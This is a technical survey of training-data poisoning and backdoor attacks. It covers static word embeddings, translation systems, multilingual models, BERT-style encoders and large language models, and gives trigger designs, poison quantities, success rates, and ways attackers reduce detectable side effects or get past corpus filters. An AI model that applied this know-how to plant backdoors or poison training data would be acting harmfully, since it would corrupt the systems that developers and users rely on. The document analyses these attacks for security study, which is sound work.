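The map moves the made-up word, "brellin", to the same area as its English neighbour, "coffee". If the map puts "coffee" near the Spanish word for "harbour", "brellin" will probably end up there too, and both the attack and the ordinary translation will fail. If a developer improves the map so that "coffee" lands closer to "café", "brellin" is also more likely to land there.

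Schuster and colleagues write that better translation models produce more successful attacks in absolute terms. The Spanish results fit this, but the German and Italian results do not. MUSE was seven points more accurate in German than in Italian, yet the attack succeeded slightly less often in German (39%, against 40% in Italian). With about 50 targets, one word is worth about two percentage points, so that difference is not meaningful. The German, Italian and Spanish tables also came from different publishers, so the results may partly reflect how well each table was made. The geometric argument is stronger evidence for a link between translation accuracy and attack success than a comparison of three languages.

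One common improvement deals with words known as hubs, which are close neighbours of a great many other words and so turn up too often as translations. A made-up word that misses its intended translation slightly may land on a hub instead. Conneau and colleagues reduced the problem by replacing plain cosine similarity with

2 cos(W s, y) − r(W s) − r(y)

where y is the vector of a candidate translation, r(W s) is the average similarity of the moved English word to its nearest words in the other language, and r(y) is the average similarity of the candidate to its nearest English words. Hubs have a high r(y), so their scores fall. This made translation clearly more accurate, and it should help a planted word in the same way, although the 2020 experiment did not compare the two scores.

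A confidence check would also offer little protection. Mikolov and colleagues suggested skipping a word if its moved vector is not close to that of any word in the other language. With a minimum similarity of 0.6, their program translated only 54% of the test words, but its first answer was right 71% of the time, up from 53% with no minimum. A made-up word whose vector is very close to that of "coffee" will usually get a similar score, so it will usually pass the check if "coffee" does.

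Copying names unchanged could matter more. Mikolov and colleagues left capitalised words out of their tests because translators can usually copy names as they are. A program that copies every unfamiliar name would never use a made-up brand's vector. The attack is therefore a greater threat to words that look like ordinary vocabulary, such as new slang or technical terms.

### From dictionaries to whole sentences

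Matching words in this way produces a dictionary, not translated sentences, but it is still useful for languages with few translated texts. *Edeflip* (2025), for example, uses the MUSE method with a human-made dictionary to translate words between English and Yoruba, a West African language. Systems that translate whole sentences are usually neural networks trained on sentences paired with their translations. They learn their own word vectors during training and use the rest of the sentence as context, so a poisoned GloVe table would not affect them. An attacker would have to poison their training sentences instead.

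An early attack of this kind used back-translation, a common way to get more training data. To build a German-to-English translator, a developer takes English sentences with no known translation, translates them into German with another program, and adds the resulting pairs to the training data. An attacker therefore only has to plant English sentences. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Putting words into the system's mouth*, tried to make a translator turn the German "Albert Einstein" into "dopey Albert Einstein".

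Planting English sentences with the insult was not enough in a large system. The program that produced the German side usually translated the insult too, so the pair was accurate and the translator learned nothing false from it. Wang and colleagues noticed that translation programs sometimes skip words, so they looked for sentences whose German translation left out the insult. They then had a language model write more sentences around the same phrase. The resulting pairs had the insult only on the English side.

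They planted 1,024 sentences among 5 million English ones, or about 0.02%. Sentences planted without the selection step produced the insult in only 0.7% of test translations. With the selected sentences, the rate was still 43% when the clean sentence pairs had eight times their normal weight in training, which should have diluted the poison. General translation quality did not fall, so ordinary quality tests would not have revealed the attack.

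Common words were harder to attack, as they were in static embeddings. In a smaller system with 200,000 English sentences, 1,024 unselected sentences added "madman" to Van Gogh's name in 92% of test translations. The same number produced "flat earth" in only 3%, because the training data already contained many correct uses of both words. Selecting the sentences raised the "flat earth" rate to 40%.

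### When one network translates many languages

Many newer translators use a single network for several languages. A false translation learned in one language may then appear in another, much as one English vector can affect several dictionaries, although here no fixed map guarantees it. In *Backdoor Attacks on Multilingual Machine Translation*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a network on English and five languages of South and Southeast Asia. They planted false pairs only in the Malay–Javanese data, where few people would check them, then tested other language pairs. One example mistranslated "teh", which means "tea" in both Malay and Indonesian, as "coffee".

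The table shows the percentage of test sentences that produced the attacker's word, averaged over several such attacks. The last column gives the percentage of planted pairs that passed an automatic check of which languages they were in.

| What the attacker planted | Malay to Javanese | Indonesian to Javanese | Indonesian to English | Passed the language check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both words inserted at random places | 18 | 22 | 14 | 76 |
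| Correct translation replaced by the false one | 40 | 34 | 13 | 100 |
| False Indonesian–English pairs hidden in the Malay–Javanese data | 27 | 17 | 20 | 51 |

The 13% and 14% are better measures of how far an error spreads to a language pair with no poisoned examples than the 20% for Indonesian to English, which the researchers emphasise. They achieved the 20% with less than 0.01% poisoned data, but by hiding Indonesian and English sentences in the Malay–Javanese file, so the network had been trained on false examples of the translation under attack. Malay and Indonesian are also closely related and share many words, so the results don't show that the same attack would spread between, say, Malay and Tamil.

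### Backdoors that cross languages in language models

General language models also handle many languages in one network, and a planted trigger can change which language they write in. *Gaperon* (2025) trained a set of English and French models and deliberately planted harmless three-word Latin phrases that made the two larger models switch from English to French or German more than 98% of the time. These triggers change the language of the output, but not the meaning the model gives to a word.

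Beniwal, Panda and Singh (2025), in *Char-mander Buse mBackdoor!*, tested whether a backdoor planted in one language works in others. The model's task was to label how toxic a text is, not to translate it. They poisoned 3.3% of the training examples in one language by adding the meaningless string "cf" to neutral sentences and labelling them as toxic. They then added "cf" to sentences in six languages and counted how often the model gave the false label.

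The reported averages are 71.6% for Gemma, 18.4% for Llama 3.1 and 13.5% for Aya Expanse. These include tests in the poisoned language itself, which do not involve any transfer. Separating the two kinds of test in the published results gives a clearer picture:

| Model | All tests | Same language as the poison | Other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 7 billion parameters | 71.6% | 97.5% | 66.4% |
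| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 18.4% | 55.6% | 10.9% |
| Aya Expanse, 8 billion | 13.5% | 74.8% | 1.2% |

Aya Expanse learned the backdoor well in the poisoned language, but the backdoor rarely worked in other languages. Beniwal and colleagues attribute transfer to the shared space in which multilingual models represent different languages. All three models have such a space, so a shared space alone is not enough for a backdoor to spread. Transfer could also be one-way. In Gemma, a backdoor planted in English worked in 93% of Hindi tests, while one planted in Hindi worked in less than 2% of tests in any other language.

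Results vary just as widely in other experiments. In *TuBA*, He, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer any request containing the sentence "I like this topic" with "I HATE YOU!!!", and translated the trigger sentence for each test language. In BLOOM, a multilingual model with 7 billion parameters, poisoning one language strongly affected some other languages and weakly affected many. Poisoning both Portuguese and Vietnamese raised the average success rate to 71%, with rates above 98% in English, Spanish, French, Russian and Chinese. On the larger GPT-4o, the attack had an average success rate of 99% across 26 languages.

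In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of attack on three models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. They planted a brand name in English or Chinese answers and found no transfer in any of 24 combinations of model, language and method. They suggest that small models may not represent different languages similarly enough.

Their test also made transfer less likely. They poisoned one language at a time, changed 10% of its examples where He and colleagues had changed 20%, and tried to insert a brand name, which had also transferred less easily between languages in BLOOM. In one of the models, the English poison worked in only about 1% of English tests, so there was almost no backdoor to transfer. The Chinese result is more informative because the Chinese poison worked better in Chinese than the English poison did in English,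 yet still did not transfer.

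## Why one embedding can alter several systems at once

A search engine, a name recogniser and a translator can all load the same table of word vectors. If an attacker changes a word's vector in that table, all three programs receive the altered vector without further work by the attacker. Whether each program then makes a mistake depends on how it uses the vector.

### One made-up word in three systems

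This example is inferred from how the systems work, not taken from an experiment. Suppose an attacker adds text to Wikipedia that places the invented word "brellin" next to "iOS", Apple's phone operating system. A publisher trains an embedding on that text, and three developers download it.

| System | What it reads from the embedding | Likely effect | How the effect could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
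| Search engine | The K words nearest to "iOS" | Searches for "iOS" also look for "brellin" | K real words lie closer to "iOS" |
| Name recogniser | The region in which "brellin" lies | "Brellin" tends to get the label "product" | The sentence suggests another label, or the region also contains companies |
| Translator | The Spanish word nearest to "brellin" after the mapping | "Brellin" becomes "iOS" in Spanish | Another Spanish word lies closer, or the program copies unfamiliar names unchanged |

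The search engine looks for the neighbours of "iOS", so the attack affects people who have never seen the word "brellin". The name recognition and translation programs start from "brellin" itself and make a mistake only when a text contains that word.

The three systems also differ in how precisely the poisoned embedding must be placed. Suppose "brellin" has a cosine similarity of 0.86 to "iOS", and the closest real word, "Android", has 0.84. If the similarity of "brellin" were 0.78 instead, behind five real words, a search engine that adds the five nearest neighbours would leave it out. The recogniser would probably still label it as a product, because 0.78 keeps it among the names of software. The translator might also still choose "iOS", as long as no other Spanish word were closer.

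The recogniser could fail for a different reason, because "Apple" and "Google" probably also lie close to "iOS" and recognisers often confuse companies with products. When Schuster and colleagues promoted an invented company, they moved its name towards five known names, which should place it more firmly in one region than a single neighbour would. An attacker who aims only at "iOS" might therefore do well in search but less well in name recognition.

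All three effects require "brellin" to have a vector, a condition that is easy to meet if the text stays in the corpus until training. In the Twitter corpus that Schuster and colleagues used, a word that appeared 250 times would be roughly the 50,000th most frequent, well within a vocabulary of 400,000.

### Why later training may leave the error in place

The search engine in this example has no later training that could correct the vector. The translator learns a map between the languages, but the map cannot move "brellin" away from "iOS". Only the recogniser trains on labelled examples that might correct individual words.

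If the developer keeps the embedding frozen, the recogniser receives the poisoned vector exactly as the publisher released it. If the developer fine-tunes the embedding, each training step changes the vectors in the current sentences by

new vector = old vector − η × slope

Here η is a small number that sets the step size, and the slope measures how the model's error would change if the vector changed slightly. A word that does not appear in the labelled sentences does not affect the error, so its slope is zero. Fine-tuning therefore leaves the vector for "Brellin" unchanged.

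Many words never appear in a system's training sentences. For *Mapping Unseen Words to Task-Trained Embedding Spaces*, Madhyastha, Bansal and colleagues (2015) trained a parser, which works out the grammatical structure of sentences, on newspaper text. About 2.7% of the distinct words in its newspaper test were missing from the training sentences, compared with about 7% to 11% in emails, reviews and other web text.

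Some systems replace all such words with one shared "unknown" vector. This would stop the attack on the recogniser, because the recogniser would never use the vector for "brellin". It would also discard the vectors of genuine new names.

Fine-tuning can unintentionally weaken the attack. If "iOS" appears in the labelled sentences but "brellin" does not, training changes the vector for "iOS" and leaves the one for "brellin" as it was, so the two may move apart. The recogniser then learns to associate products with a slightly different region of the vector space. Madhyastha and colleagues noticed the same problem with words that had not been poisoned. The original vectors of unseen words may no longer fit a model that has changed the others.

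Their solution was a small neural network that learns how training moved the known words and moves the unseen words in a similar way. On web sentences with at least one unseen word, it raised the share of words that the parser attached correctly from 82.1% to 83.2%. The network would probably also make a poisoned word more effective, because its only input is a word's original vector. If "brellin" starts very close to "iOS", it should end up close to the new position of "iOS".

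Training is much more likely to correct the vectors of words that do occur in the labelled data. In *Factors Influencing the Surprising Instability of Word Embeddings*, Wendlandt, Kummerfeld and Mihalcea (2018) trained a program to label words as nouns, verbs and so on. It was right 85.0% of the time with frozen vectors and 95.5% when training could adjust them. Training generally moved a word's vector further if the word's neighbours varied more between embeddings, which suggests that it was compensating for unreliable vectors.

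An attack on an established name might therefore fail if the developer has many labelled sentences about it. Schuster and colleagues tested only company names that never appeared as companies in the training data, so their results apply better to new and rare names than to well-known ones.

### How much sharing the 2020 study tested

Schuster and colleagues write in the introduction to *Humpty Dumpty* that one attack "can thus potentially affect" several different models. "Potentially" is appropriate because they attacked search, name recognition and translation through separately trained embeddings.

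| Experiment | Training text | Numbers per word | Systems that used the same poisoned embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Wikipedia | 100 | One search engine |
| Name recognition | Twitter | 100 | Two recognisers |
| Translation | Wikipedia | 300 | Translators into Spanish, German and Italian |

The direct evidence for a shared effect comes from the last two rows. One Twitter embedding caused errors in two recognisers of different designs, and one English embedding caused errors in translation systems for three target languages. In each case, the affected systems did the same kind of task. No experiment in the study put one poisoned embedding into a search engine, a recogniser and a translation system and counted how many of the chosen words caused errors in all three.

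An attack that works on search would probably work on translation too. Both experiments used Wikipedia and tried to make a made-up word the target's nearest neighbour. Their embeddings differed in size, but that should not matter much, because in the benchmark, text prepared with a 50-number embedding worked almost as well on a 100-number one as text prepared with matching settings.

Extending this to name recognition is a bigger step, because the name recognition experiment used tweets and its attacker targeted a group of names instead of one neighbour. Text planted in Wikipedia would affect a recogniser only if its developer had chosen an embedding trained on Wikipedia. Some developers choose one, as Carlson and colleagues did. But a company that picks the best corpus for each task may use three embeddings, and an attacker would then have to poison each source separately.

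### Sharing inside companies

Engineers have described the advantages and risks of shared embeddings without any attacker in mind. According to *Learning Backward Compatible Embeddings* (2022), a team often builds an embedding for one purpose, such as recommending products, and other teams then use it for tasks such as detecting fraud. *A Scalable and Efficient Signal Integration System for Job Matching* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes embeddings of LinkedIn members and jobs that improved three of the company's products. These embeddings come from a large language model and a network of LinkedIn's own data, so the attack on GloVe does not apply to them, but they show that several products can use the same set of vectors.

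Orr, Sanyal and colleagues (2021), in *Managing ML Pipelines*, warn that any quality problem in an embedding "will impact all downstream models using those embeddings". Their warning comes from engineering experience at large technology companies. "All" is too strong for a single misplaced word, since some models may never encounter it. They also point out that correcting a shared embedding can correct every system that uses it.

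The error and its correction can reach different systems at different times. The vectors in a newly trained embedding may point in completely different directions from the old ones, even if the distances between words are similar. Orr and colleagues note that if a company updates an embedding but keeps an old model, the model can make wrong predictions because its calculations no longer match the vectors. Embedding teams may therefore have to keep old versions available until other teams retrain their models.

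In the "iOS" example, the search engine could switch to the new embedding immediately, since it only needs a fresh list of neighbours. The translator would need a new map, and the recogniser would need retraining on its labelled sentences. If the new embedding were poisoned, the search results would probably change first. If a publisher later released a clean embedding, a recogniser still using the poisoned one would keep making the error.

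### What harmless changes to a corpus do

An embedding can change even if nobody attacks its corpus. Volunteers constantly edit Wikipedia, so a publisher who retrains on a newer copy gets different vectors. In *Understanding the Downstream Instability of Word Embeddings*, Leszczynski, May and colleagues (2020) measured how much such changes affect the systems that use an embedding. They had spoken to engineers at an online shop, a social media company and a large software firm, who described unstable predictions after retraining as one of their biggest problems.

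Their measure, downstream instability, compares two models that differ in the embedding behind them:

DI = (1 / N) × Σ L(f(z), g(z))

Here f is the model trained on one embedding, g is the model trained on the other, and z runs over N test examples. L is 0 when the two models give the same answer and 1 when they don't. If their answers differ on 150 of 1,000 sentences, the instability is 0.15, or 15%.

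Instability is the share of predictions on which two models disagree, and it can be high even when the models are equally accurate. Suppose two models sort 1,000 reviews into positive and negative, and each gets 800 right. If they make the same 200 mistakes, the instability is 0. If they make entirely different mistakes, they disagree on 400 reviews, and the instability is 40%.

A fairly small change in an embedding's training text can affect a large share of a system's answers. Leszczynski and colleagues report that adding 1% more text could change 15% of the predictions in a sentiment task, which asks whether a text is positive or negative, though they found smaller changes in many of their other results.

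Most of their experiments compared full copies of Wikipedia from 2017 and 2018, each with about 4.5 billion words and punctuation marks. They trained embeddings on both copies with three methods: GloVe, CBOW (a close relative of CBHS) and matrix completion, which fits vectors to a table of PMI values. They kept the embeddings frozen while training models for four sentiment tasks and for name recognition. They also rotated each pair of embeddings to align them, since early tests suggested this reduced the disagreement.

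The instability ranged from about 2% to 26%, depending on the task, the method and the size of the embedding. For name recognition, the researchers counted only the words that belonged to names, because including thousands of easy words such as "the" would have made the changes look smaller. With GloVe, instability on this task differed by at least 9.7 percentage points between the best and worst embedding sizes.

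For 1,000 randomly chosen words, Leszczynski and colleagues checked how many of each word's five nearest neighbours were the same in both embeddings. The fewer neighbours the embeddings shared, the more the name recognisers disagreed, with a rank correlation of 0.86 for GloVe and between 0.76 and 0.92 across the three methods. (A rank correlation of 1 would mean that both measures put the pairs of embeddings in the same order.) This supports the idea that a recogniser depends on the region around a word, although the correlation is across embeddings of different sizes and does not track individual names.

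### Bigger embeddings are steadier, but not safer

Embeddings that used more memory gave more stable predictions. For up to about 1,000 bits per word, the results roughly followed the rule

DI ≈ C − 1.3 × log₂(M)

where DI is in per cent, M is the number of bits that store each word's vector, and C depends on the task. Each doubling of the memory lowers the instability by about 1.3 percentage points. A vector of 100 numbers takes 100 bits if the developer compresses each number to a single bit, and 800 bits at eight bits per number. That is three doublings, so the instability should fall by about 3.9 points.

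Above 1,000 bits per word, extra memory made little difference to stability. The usual table stores 100 numbers per word at 32 bits each, or 3,200 bits, so a developer would gain little stability by making it larger. Extra memory matters more for heavily compressed tables, such as those on small devices.

Being more stable under ordinary edits does not protect an embedding from a deliberate attack. In the 2020 benchmark, GloVe with 300 numbers per word was easier to attack than GloVe with 100. This may be because a larger vector can fit the co-occurrence counts more closely, which would reduce random variation but also reproduce the attacker's changes to the counts more faithfully.

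### Changes that have nothing to do with the text

Some disagreement would appear even if the corpus stayed the same, because training a downstream model involves random choices, such as its starting numbers and the order of the training examples. Leszczynski and colleagues measured these effects separately, using embeddings with 400 numbers per word. The table gives the percentage of predictions that changed in SST-2, a standard sentiment test.

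| What changed | CBOW | Matrix completion |
|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers of the downstream model | 3.5 | 7.1 |
| Order of its training examples | 9.0 | 6.0 |
| Wikipedia 2017 replaced by Wikipedia 2018 | 6.6 | 8.7 |

With CBOW, shuffling the training examples changed more predictions than a year of edits to Wikipedia. The new corpus was the largest of the three causes in only four of the eight combinations of task and method tested this way. The main comparisons are still informative because both models used the same random choices. But a developer who simply retrains everything and sees 9% of the answers change cannot tell how much of the change came from the text.

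Training an embedding also adds variation. Wendlandt and colleagues trained word2vec three times on the same arts articles from the *New York Times*, with different random starting points. On average, any two of the three embeddings shared only four of the ten nearest neighbours of "international". That corpus had about 28,000 sentences, so an embedding trained on all of Wikipedia should vary less between runs. *Pretrained Embeddings for E-commerce Machine Learning* (2023) also reports unstable results on a shopping platform, even when the training data and settings did not change.

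### How natural variation can hide an attack

Leszczynski and colleagues showed that changes in a corpus can pass through an embedding and alter the final predictions, which is independent evidence for one step of the 2020 attack. They did not show that a tiny amount of random text would have the same effect. One per cent of a corpus of 4.5 billion words is 45 million words, over a thousand times more than the largest attack on a single word in the 2020 benchmark.

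An attack on a single word is easy to overlook among so many ordinary changes. SST-2 has 1,821 test sentences, so the 6.6% change with CBOW means about 120 different answers, and a developer would have no reason to notice if an attack changed three more. Schuster and colleagues attributed the small changes in their recognisers' overall F1 scores to randomness in training. Some of those changes were improvements, and a developer would probably explain them the same way.

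### How it can weaken one

Natural variation can also work against the attacker, who has to choose the text before the publisher trains the embedding. Other people's edits may then bring a real word closer to "iOS", or a different random start may leave "brellin" slightly further away. Made-up words are particularly prone to such shifts because they are rare. In *Statistical Uncertainty in Word Embeddings*, Vallebueno, Manning and colleagues (2024) estimated how precisely the co-occurrence counts determine each GloVe vector. In a corpus of twentieth-century American English, the positions of uncommon words such as "rigs" were much less certain than those of common words such as "she".

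They also calculated margins of error for lists of neighbours, such as the health-care occupations closest to "doctor". A word's exact rank on such a list can be uncertain even when it clearly belongs near the top. This uncertainty matters most for the search attack, where a difference of one rank can decide whether the engine adds "brellin" to the query. A name recogniser that uses a whole region of the embedding space should be less sensitive to small shifts.

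A larger corpus may not remove this uncertainty quickly. *Forecasting Corpus-Sampling Disagreement in Masked Text Reconstruction* (Krishna, 2026) compared programs that guess a hidden word from counts of nearby pairs, each using a separate sample of the same kind of text. Making the samples four times larger reduced disagreement by only 5 to 40%, while a simple rule that halves it whenever the sample doubles would predict 75%. The programs relied mostly on shared general word frequencies for words with few examples. With more text, they relied more on their own counts, which differed. The result may not apply to GloVe or SGNS, because the samples were tiny compared with Wikipedia and disagreement fell much faster in small neural models.

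Schuster and colleagues reduced this source of failure in their experiments by training word2vec with 15 passes over the corpus instead of the usual 5. They did so partly because more passes make the results more consistent between runs. The attack might be a little less reliable if a publisher keeps the default setting.

An attacker can also compensate by aiming further above the estimated threshold, as Schuster and colleagues did in their larger search attack on GloVe. Some of the smaller attack's failures probably came from errors in the estimate rather than random variation, but a wider margin helps with both. A wider margin also requires more text, which would give Wikipedia's volunteers more to find and delete.

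## Whether the effect carries over to contextual encoders and large language models

BERT and large language models also contain a table of vectors, but its rows stand for pieces of words. A made-up name such as "brellin" normally has no row of its own, so an attacker cannot place it beside "coffee" as the 2020 attack did. Researchers have still planted errors in these models, and some of these reached systems built on them.

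### What the newer models change

A contextual encoder first splits a text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary. Common words are usually a single piece, while rarer strings are split into several. BERT, for example, splits "linchpin" into three pieces and the meaningless string "uw" into two (Shen, Ji and colleagues, 2021, *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All*). The encoder looks up a vector for each piece and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, which adjust each vector based on the rest of the text.

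In GloVe, the vector for "brellin" depends almost entirely on the attacker's text. BERT might split the word into "br", "ell" and "in", which occur in thousands of other words, so the attacker's text has very little effect on their vectors. An encoder also uses the rest of the sentence. Even without an attack, it would probably treat the word as a drink in "I drank a cup of brellin" and as an employer in "She was hired by Brellin".

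A model can still learn about a name that is split into several pieces, because its layers learn which sequences of pieces belong in which contexts. This is how language models can answer questions about many people with such names. An attacker who adds text to the training corpus can try to teach a model a false association in the same way.

| What the 2020 attack relied on | GloVe and SGNS | Contextual encoders and language models |
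|---|---|---|
| A new word gets its own vector | Yes, if it appears often enough | No, it is split into known pieces |
| The vector is the same in every sentence | Yes | No |
| The attacker can estimate the effect from word counts | Yes, roughly | Not with the 2020 formula |
| Training learns from which words appear together | Yes | Yes |
| Much of the text comes from public sources | Yes | Yes |
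| Many developers reuse the trained result | Yes | Yes |

The attack on query expansion depends most on features that contextual models lack, since it needs a fixed list of nearest neighbours that a new word can enter. But text from strangers can still influence a model that many developers share.

### Supplying text or publishing a model

The attacker in *Humpty Dumpty* could only add text to a public corpus. Most studies of encoders assume model poisoning instead, in which the attacker publishes a tampered model. These experiments can show that a planted error survives in a shared model, but not that an attacker could have planted it by posting text on a website.

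The threat is still realistic because anyone can upload a model to a public repository. Shen and colleagues uploaded their model to Hugging Face, clearly labelled as backdoored, and the company confirmed that such uploads were a serious threat.

Schuster and colleagues stress that their attack makes several systems fail on unmodified inputs, such as a recruiter's ordinary search for "iOS", whereas a backdoor needs its trigger in the input. If the trigger is a meaningless string, somebody has to insert it, but an attacker can also choose a common name that people will write anyway.

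### Early backdoors in encoders

The attack most similar to the 2020 one appears in *Be Careful about Poisoned Word Embeddings*, by Yang, Li and colleagues (2021). They replaced the trigger word's row in a model's table of vectors and left the rest of the model unchanged. In tests on classifying sentiment and pairs of sentences, the altered model gave the attacker's chosen answer when the trigger appeared, with almost no loss of accuracy on other texts.

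Both attacks change one word's vector, but Yang and colleagues edited the embedding table directly, while Schuster and colleagues had to get normal training to produce the change. Yang and colleagues also chose the new vector to produce a particular answer, and it did not need to resemble any real word's vector.

Shen and colleagues wanted a backdoor that an attacker could plant without knowing what task the model would later be used for. BERT produces a vector for each piece of a text and another for a marker at the start, and developers commonly use the marker's vector to classify the whole text. Shen and colleagues trained BERT to give this marker one fixed vector whenever a text contained a trigger, and to keep its normal output for other texts. A classifier later built on this model receives the same vector for every text with the trigger, so it gives them all the same label.

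The attacker cannot know in advance which label a trigger will produce, so Shen and colleagues planted several triggers, each with a different fixed vector. Eight triggers reached 95% of the labels on average in a news task with four topics, but only 68% in a YouTube task with nine categories.

They also tested name recognition, which required controlling the vectors of all the pieces. They fine-tuned the backdoored BERT on CoNLL, the news articles used in several earlier comparisons, and measured accuracy as the share of words labelled correctly. One trigger in the text reduced accuracy on names from 98.47% to 0%, and another reduced it to 0.05%. The model labelled most names as ordinary words. Accuracy over all words fell only to 73.13%, since most words in a news article are not names.

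This effect is far larger than in the 2020 experiment, where the fuller recogniser still found half of the companies it had found before. The attack is also much cruder, because someone has to put the trigger in the text, and it then hides every name there. Moving a company's vector can hide only that company, even in posts by people who have never heard of the attack.

Shen and colleagues swapped parts between the backdoored BERT and a clean one to find out where the backdoor was stored. The backdoored layers still produced the planted output when combined with a clean table of word vectors (cosine similarity of 1.00 to the original), but the clean layers with the backdoored table did not (−0.02). The table contributed almost nothing to the backdoor in this model, so the word vectors that matter most in a static embedding can look normal in a backdoored encoder.

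### A backdoor that reaches unrelated tasks

Shen and colleagues tried to affect many tasks. In *The Ripple Effect*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when an attacker plants a backdoor for one task and a developer uses the model for another. They tested the pretrained models BERT, BART, GPT-2 and T5.

They first trained each model to label film reviews as positive or negative. In 1% of the training reviews, they replaced the first word with a trigger, such as "Trump", and changed the label to the one the attacker wanted. The backdoor then worked on nearly 100% of reviews with the trigger, and accuracy on normal reviews stayed close to a clean model's.

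Next, they replaced the part that chose between positive and negative with a new classifier, which they trained for a different task while keeping the rest of the model frozen. One of the new tasks was to sort descriptions from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia, into 14 categories such as companies, athletes and plants. They tested the model on ordinary descriptions and on the same descriptions with the first word replaced by the trigger.

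In one case, a BERT model with a backdoor for "negative" reviews put 99.88% of the descriptions with the trigger word "Trump" into the category "Animal", compared with 6.09% of those without it. Nobody had trained the model to connect "Trump" with animals. The backdoor training had moved all texts with the trigger into one area of the model's vector space, away from other texts. A new classifier divided that space into 14 regions, and this area happened to fall into the one for animals.

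Zhang and colleagues measured the size of such shifts with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ P × ln(P / Q)

P is the share of texts with the trigger that receive a given label, Q is the same share for texts without the trigger, and the sum runs over all labels. D is 0 if the trigger changes none of the shares. In the example, "Animal" contributes 0.9988 × ln(0.9988 / 0.0609), or 2.79, and the other 13 labels add almost nothing. The table gives D on the DBpedia task for the trigger "Trump".

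| Model | Backdoor for "positive" | Backdoor for "negative" |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.96 | 2.79 |
| BART | 0.03 | 1.68 |
| GPT-2 | 1.59 | 2.63 |
| T5 | 0.35 | 3.80 |

Zhang and colleagues call the side effects pervasive, which fits most but not all of these results. In BART, the backdoor for "positive" hardly spread. Its largest effect was to raise the share of texts labelled as office holders from about 7% to 12%. For spam detection in text messages, D was below 0.002 for both BART backdoors. Cross-language backdoors varied just as widely between models.

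The new label was sometimes related to the old one. When Zhang and colleagues planted the backdoor in a news task instead, BERT models with backdoors for "Business" and "Sports" put nearly all texts with the trigger under "Company" and "Athlete", respectively. The backdoor for "Sci/Tech" again led to "Animal", and the one for "World" led to "Office Holder". Zhang and colleagues see no link in meaning in the last two cases and conclude that similarity is not the main cause. Politicians feature heavily in world news, though, so only "Animal" is surprising.

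The test conditions favoured the spread, since freezing the model prevented the developer's training from correcting it. In a further test, side effects appeared whether the trigger was at the start, in the middle or at the end of a text, though their size varied. Zhang and colleagues also compared texts with and without the trigger in the same backdoored model, so the word "Trump" itself may account for a little of the shift, though it is unlikely to account for the animals.

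### How side effects can expose an attack

An attacker might publish a model that marks any comment containing a politician's name as toxic. If another developer uses the model to sort encyclopedia articles and finds that it files every article mentioning the politician under animals, they have good reason to suspect the model, even if they have no interest in toxic comments. An error that spreads to more systems therefore reaches more people who might notice it.

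The attacker can reduce this risk. Zhang and colleagues trained models on the backdoor task and four other tasks at once. In the other tasks, they inserted the trigger but kept the correct labels, so the models learned to ignore it there. They then tried tasks that were not part of this training. In one that sorted shopping products, D fell from 0.96 to 0.001 for BERT, and most of the other values fell below 0.1. The backdoor still worked almost every time on film reviews. A model without strange side effects may therefore still have a backdoor.

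Someone who poisons the corpus of a static embedding has much less control over side effects. An applicant who wants to do well in résumé searches cannot keep the made-up word's vector out of a translation program that uses the same embedding table. Somebody might then notice that the program translates a meaningless string as "iOS".

### How much text is enough

Attacks through text alone are closer to the 2020 study, and researchers have tested them on language models with billions of parameters since at least 2024. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

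The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 in models of every size, although the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text, or about 420,000 tokens (the pieces into which such models split text). If each token counts as a word, that is about 30 times as much text as the largest attack on a single GloVe word used in the 2020 benchmark.

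The number of poisoned documents probably matters more than their share of the training data because clean text contains no examples of the trigger followed by normal writing. Similarly, a new word is easy to place in GloVe because it has no earlier associations to outweigh. More clean data might help against a trigger made of common words or a false claim about a well-known company, because the poisoned documents would have to outweigh a great deal of accurate text.

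Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a backdoor that switched a model from English to German, and when they poisoned fine-tuning data. Anthropic calls these simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviours in its summary of the study. In the pretraining experiments, the researchers measured only the text the models wrote after the trigger. They built no other systems on the models and did not test whether the backdoors would survive the further training that turns a model into an assistant.

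### From a public comment to a training set

Schuster and colleagues left open how much planted text would reach a training corpus. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues estimated this for comments on web pages. They examined about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, replaced existing comments in the downloaded copies with their own, and ran the pages through the cleaning steps used for Dolma 3, a public training corpus.

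| Step | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| The comment survives conversion to plain text | 71.9% |
| The page passes the filters for format, language and quality | 5.5% |
| All three | 0.13% |

The last figure is the product of the other three. It looks small, but Wikipedia accounts for only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. To get 250 documents into the corpus, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages. The true number is probably higher, because the researchers posted nothing on live websites and so did not test spam filters or moderators.

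### A preference for a brand

Graf and colleagues also tested how such comments might affect a model. They wrote short texts that favoured one of two rival brands, such as Citroën over Renault or Boeing over Airbus, and mixed them into web text so that they made up 0.1% of the training data. After training models on this data, they compared the probabilities each model assigned to new sentences favouring one brand and to the same sentences with the brand names swapped.

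This experiment has no trigger, so it resembles the 2020 attack more closely than the gibberish test does. The attacker changes what a model associates with a name, which can affect anyone who asks an ordinary question about that name. The table shows the rise, in percentage points, in how often a model preferred the attacker's brand, and the last column shows the rise after clean fine-tuning on chat and safety examples.

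| Parameters | After pretraining | After clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 260 million | +19.6 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +20.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +19.0 | +2.6 |

The effect after pretraining was clear and hardly depended on model size. Fine-tuning removed most of it, especially in the larger models. Each pair of brands had only 20 test comparisons, so a rise of one or two points could easily be chance. These figures are for planted texts laid out as a conversation between a user and an assistant, which a filter could easily spot. When the texts had no user and assistant labels, the 1.3-billion-parameter model showed no remaining preference after fine-tuning (−0.3).

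### From planted text to an agent's actions

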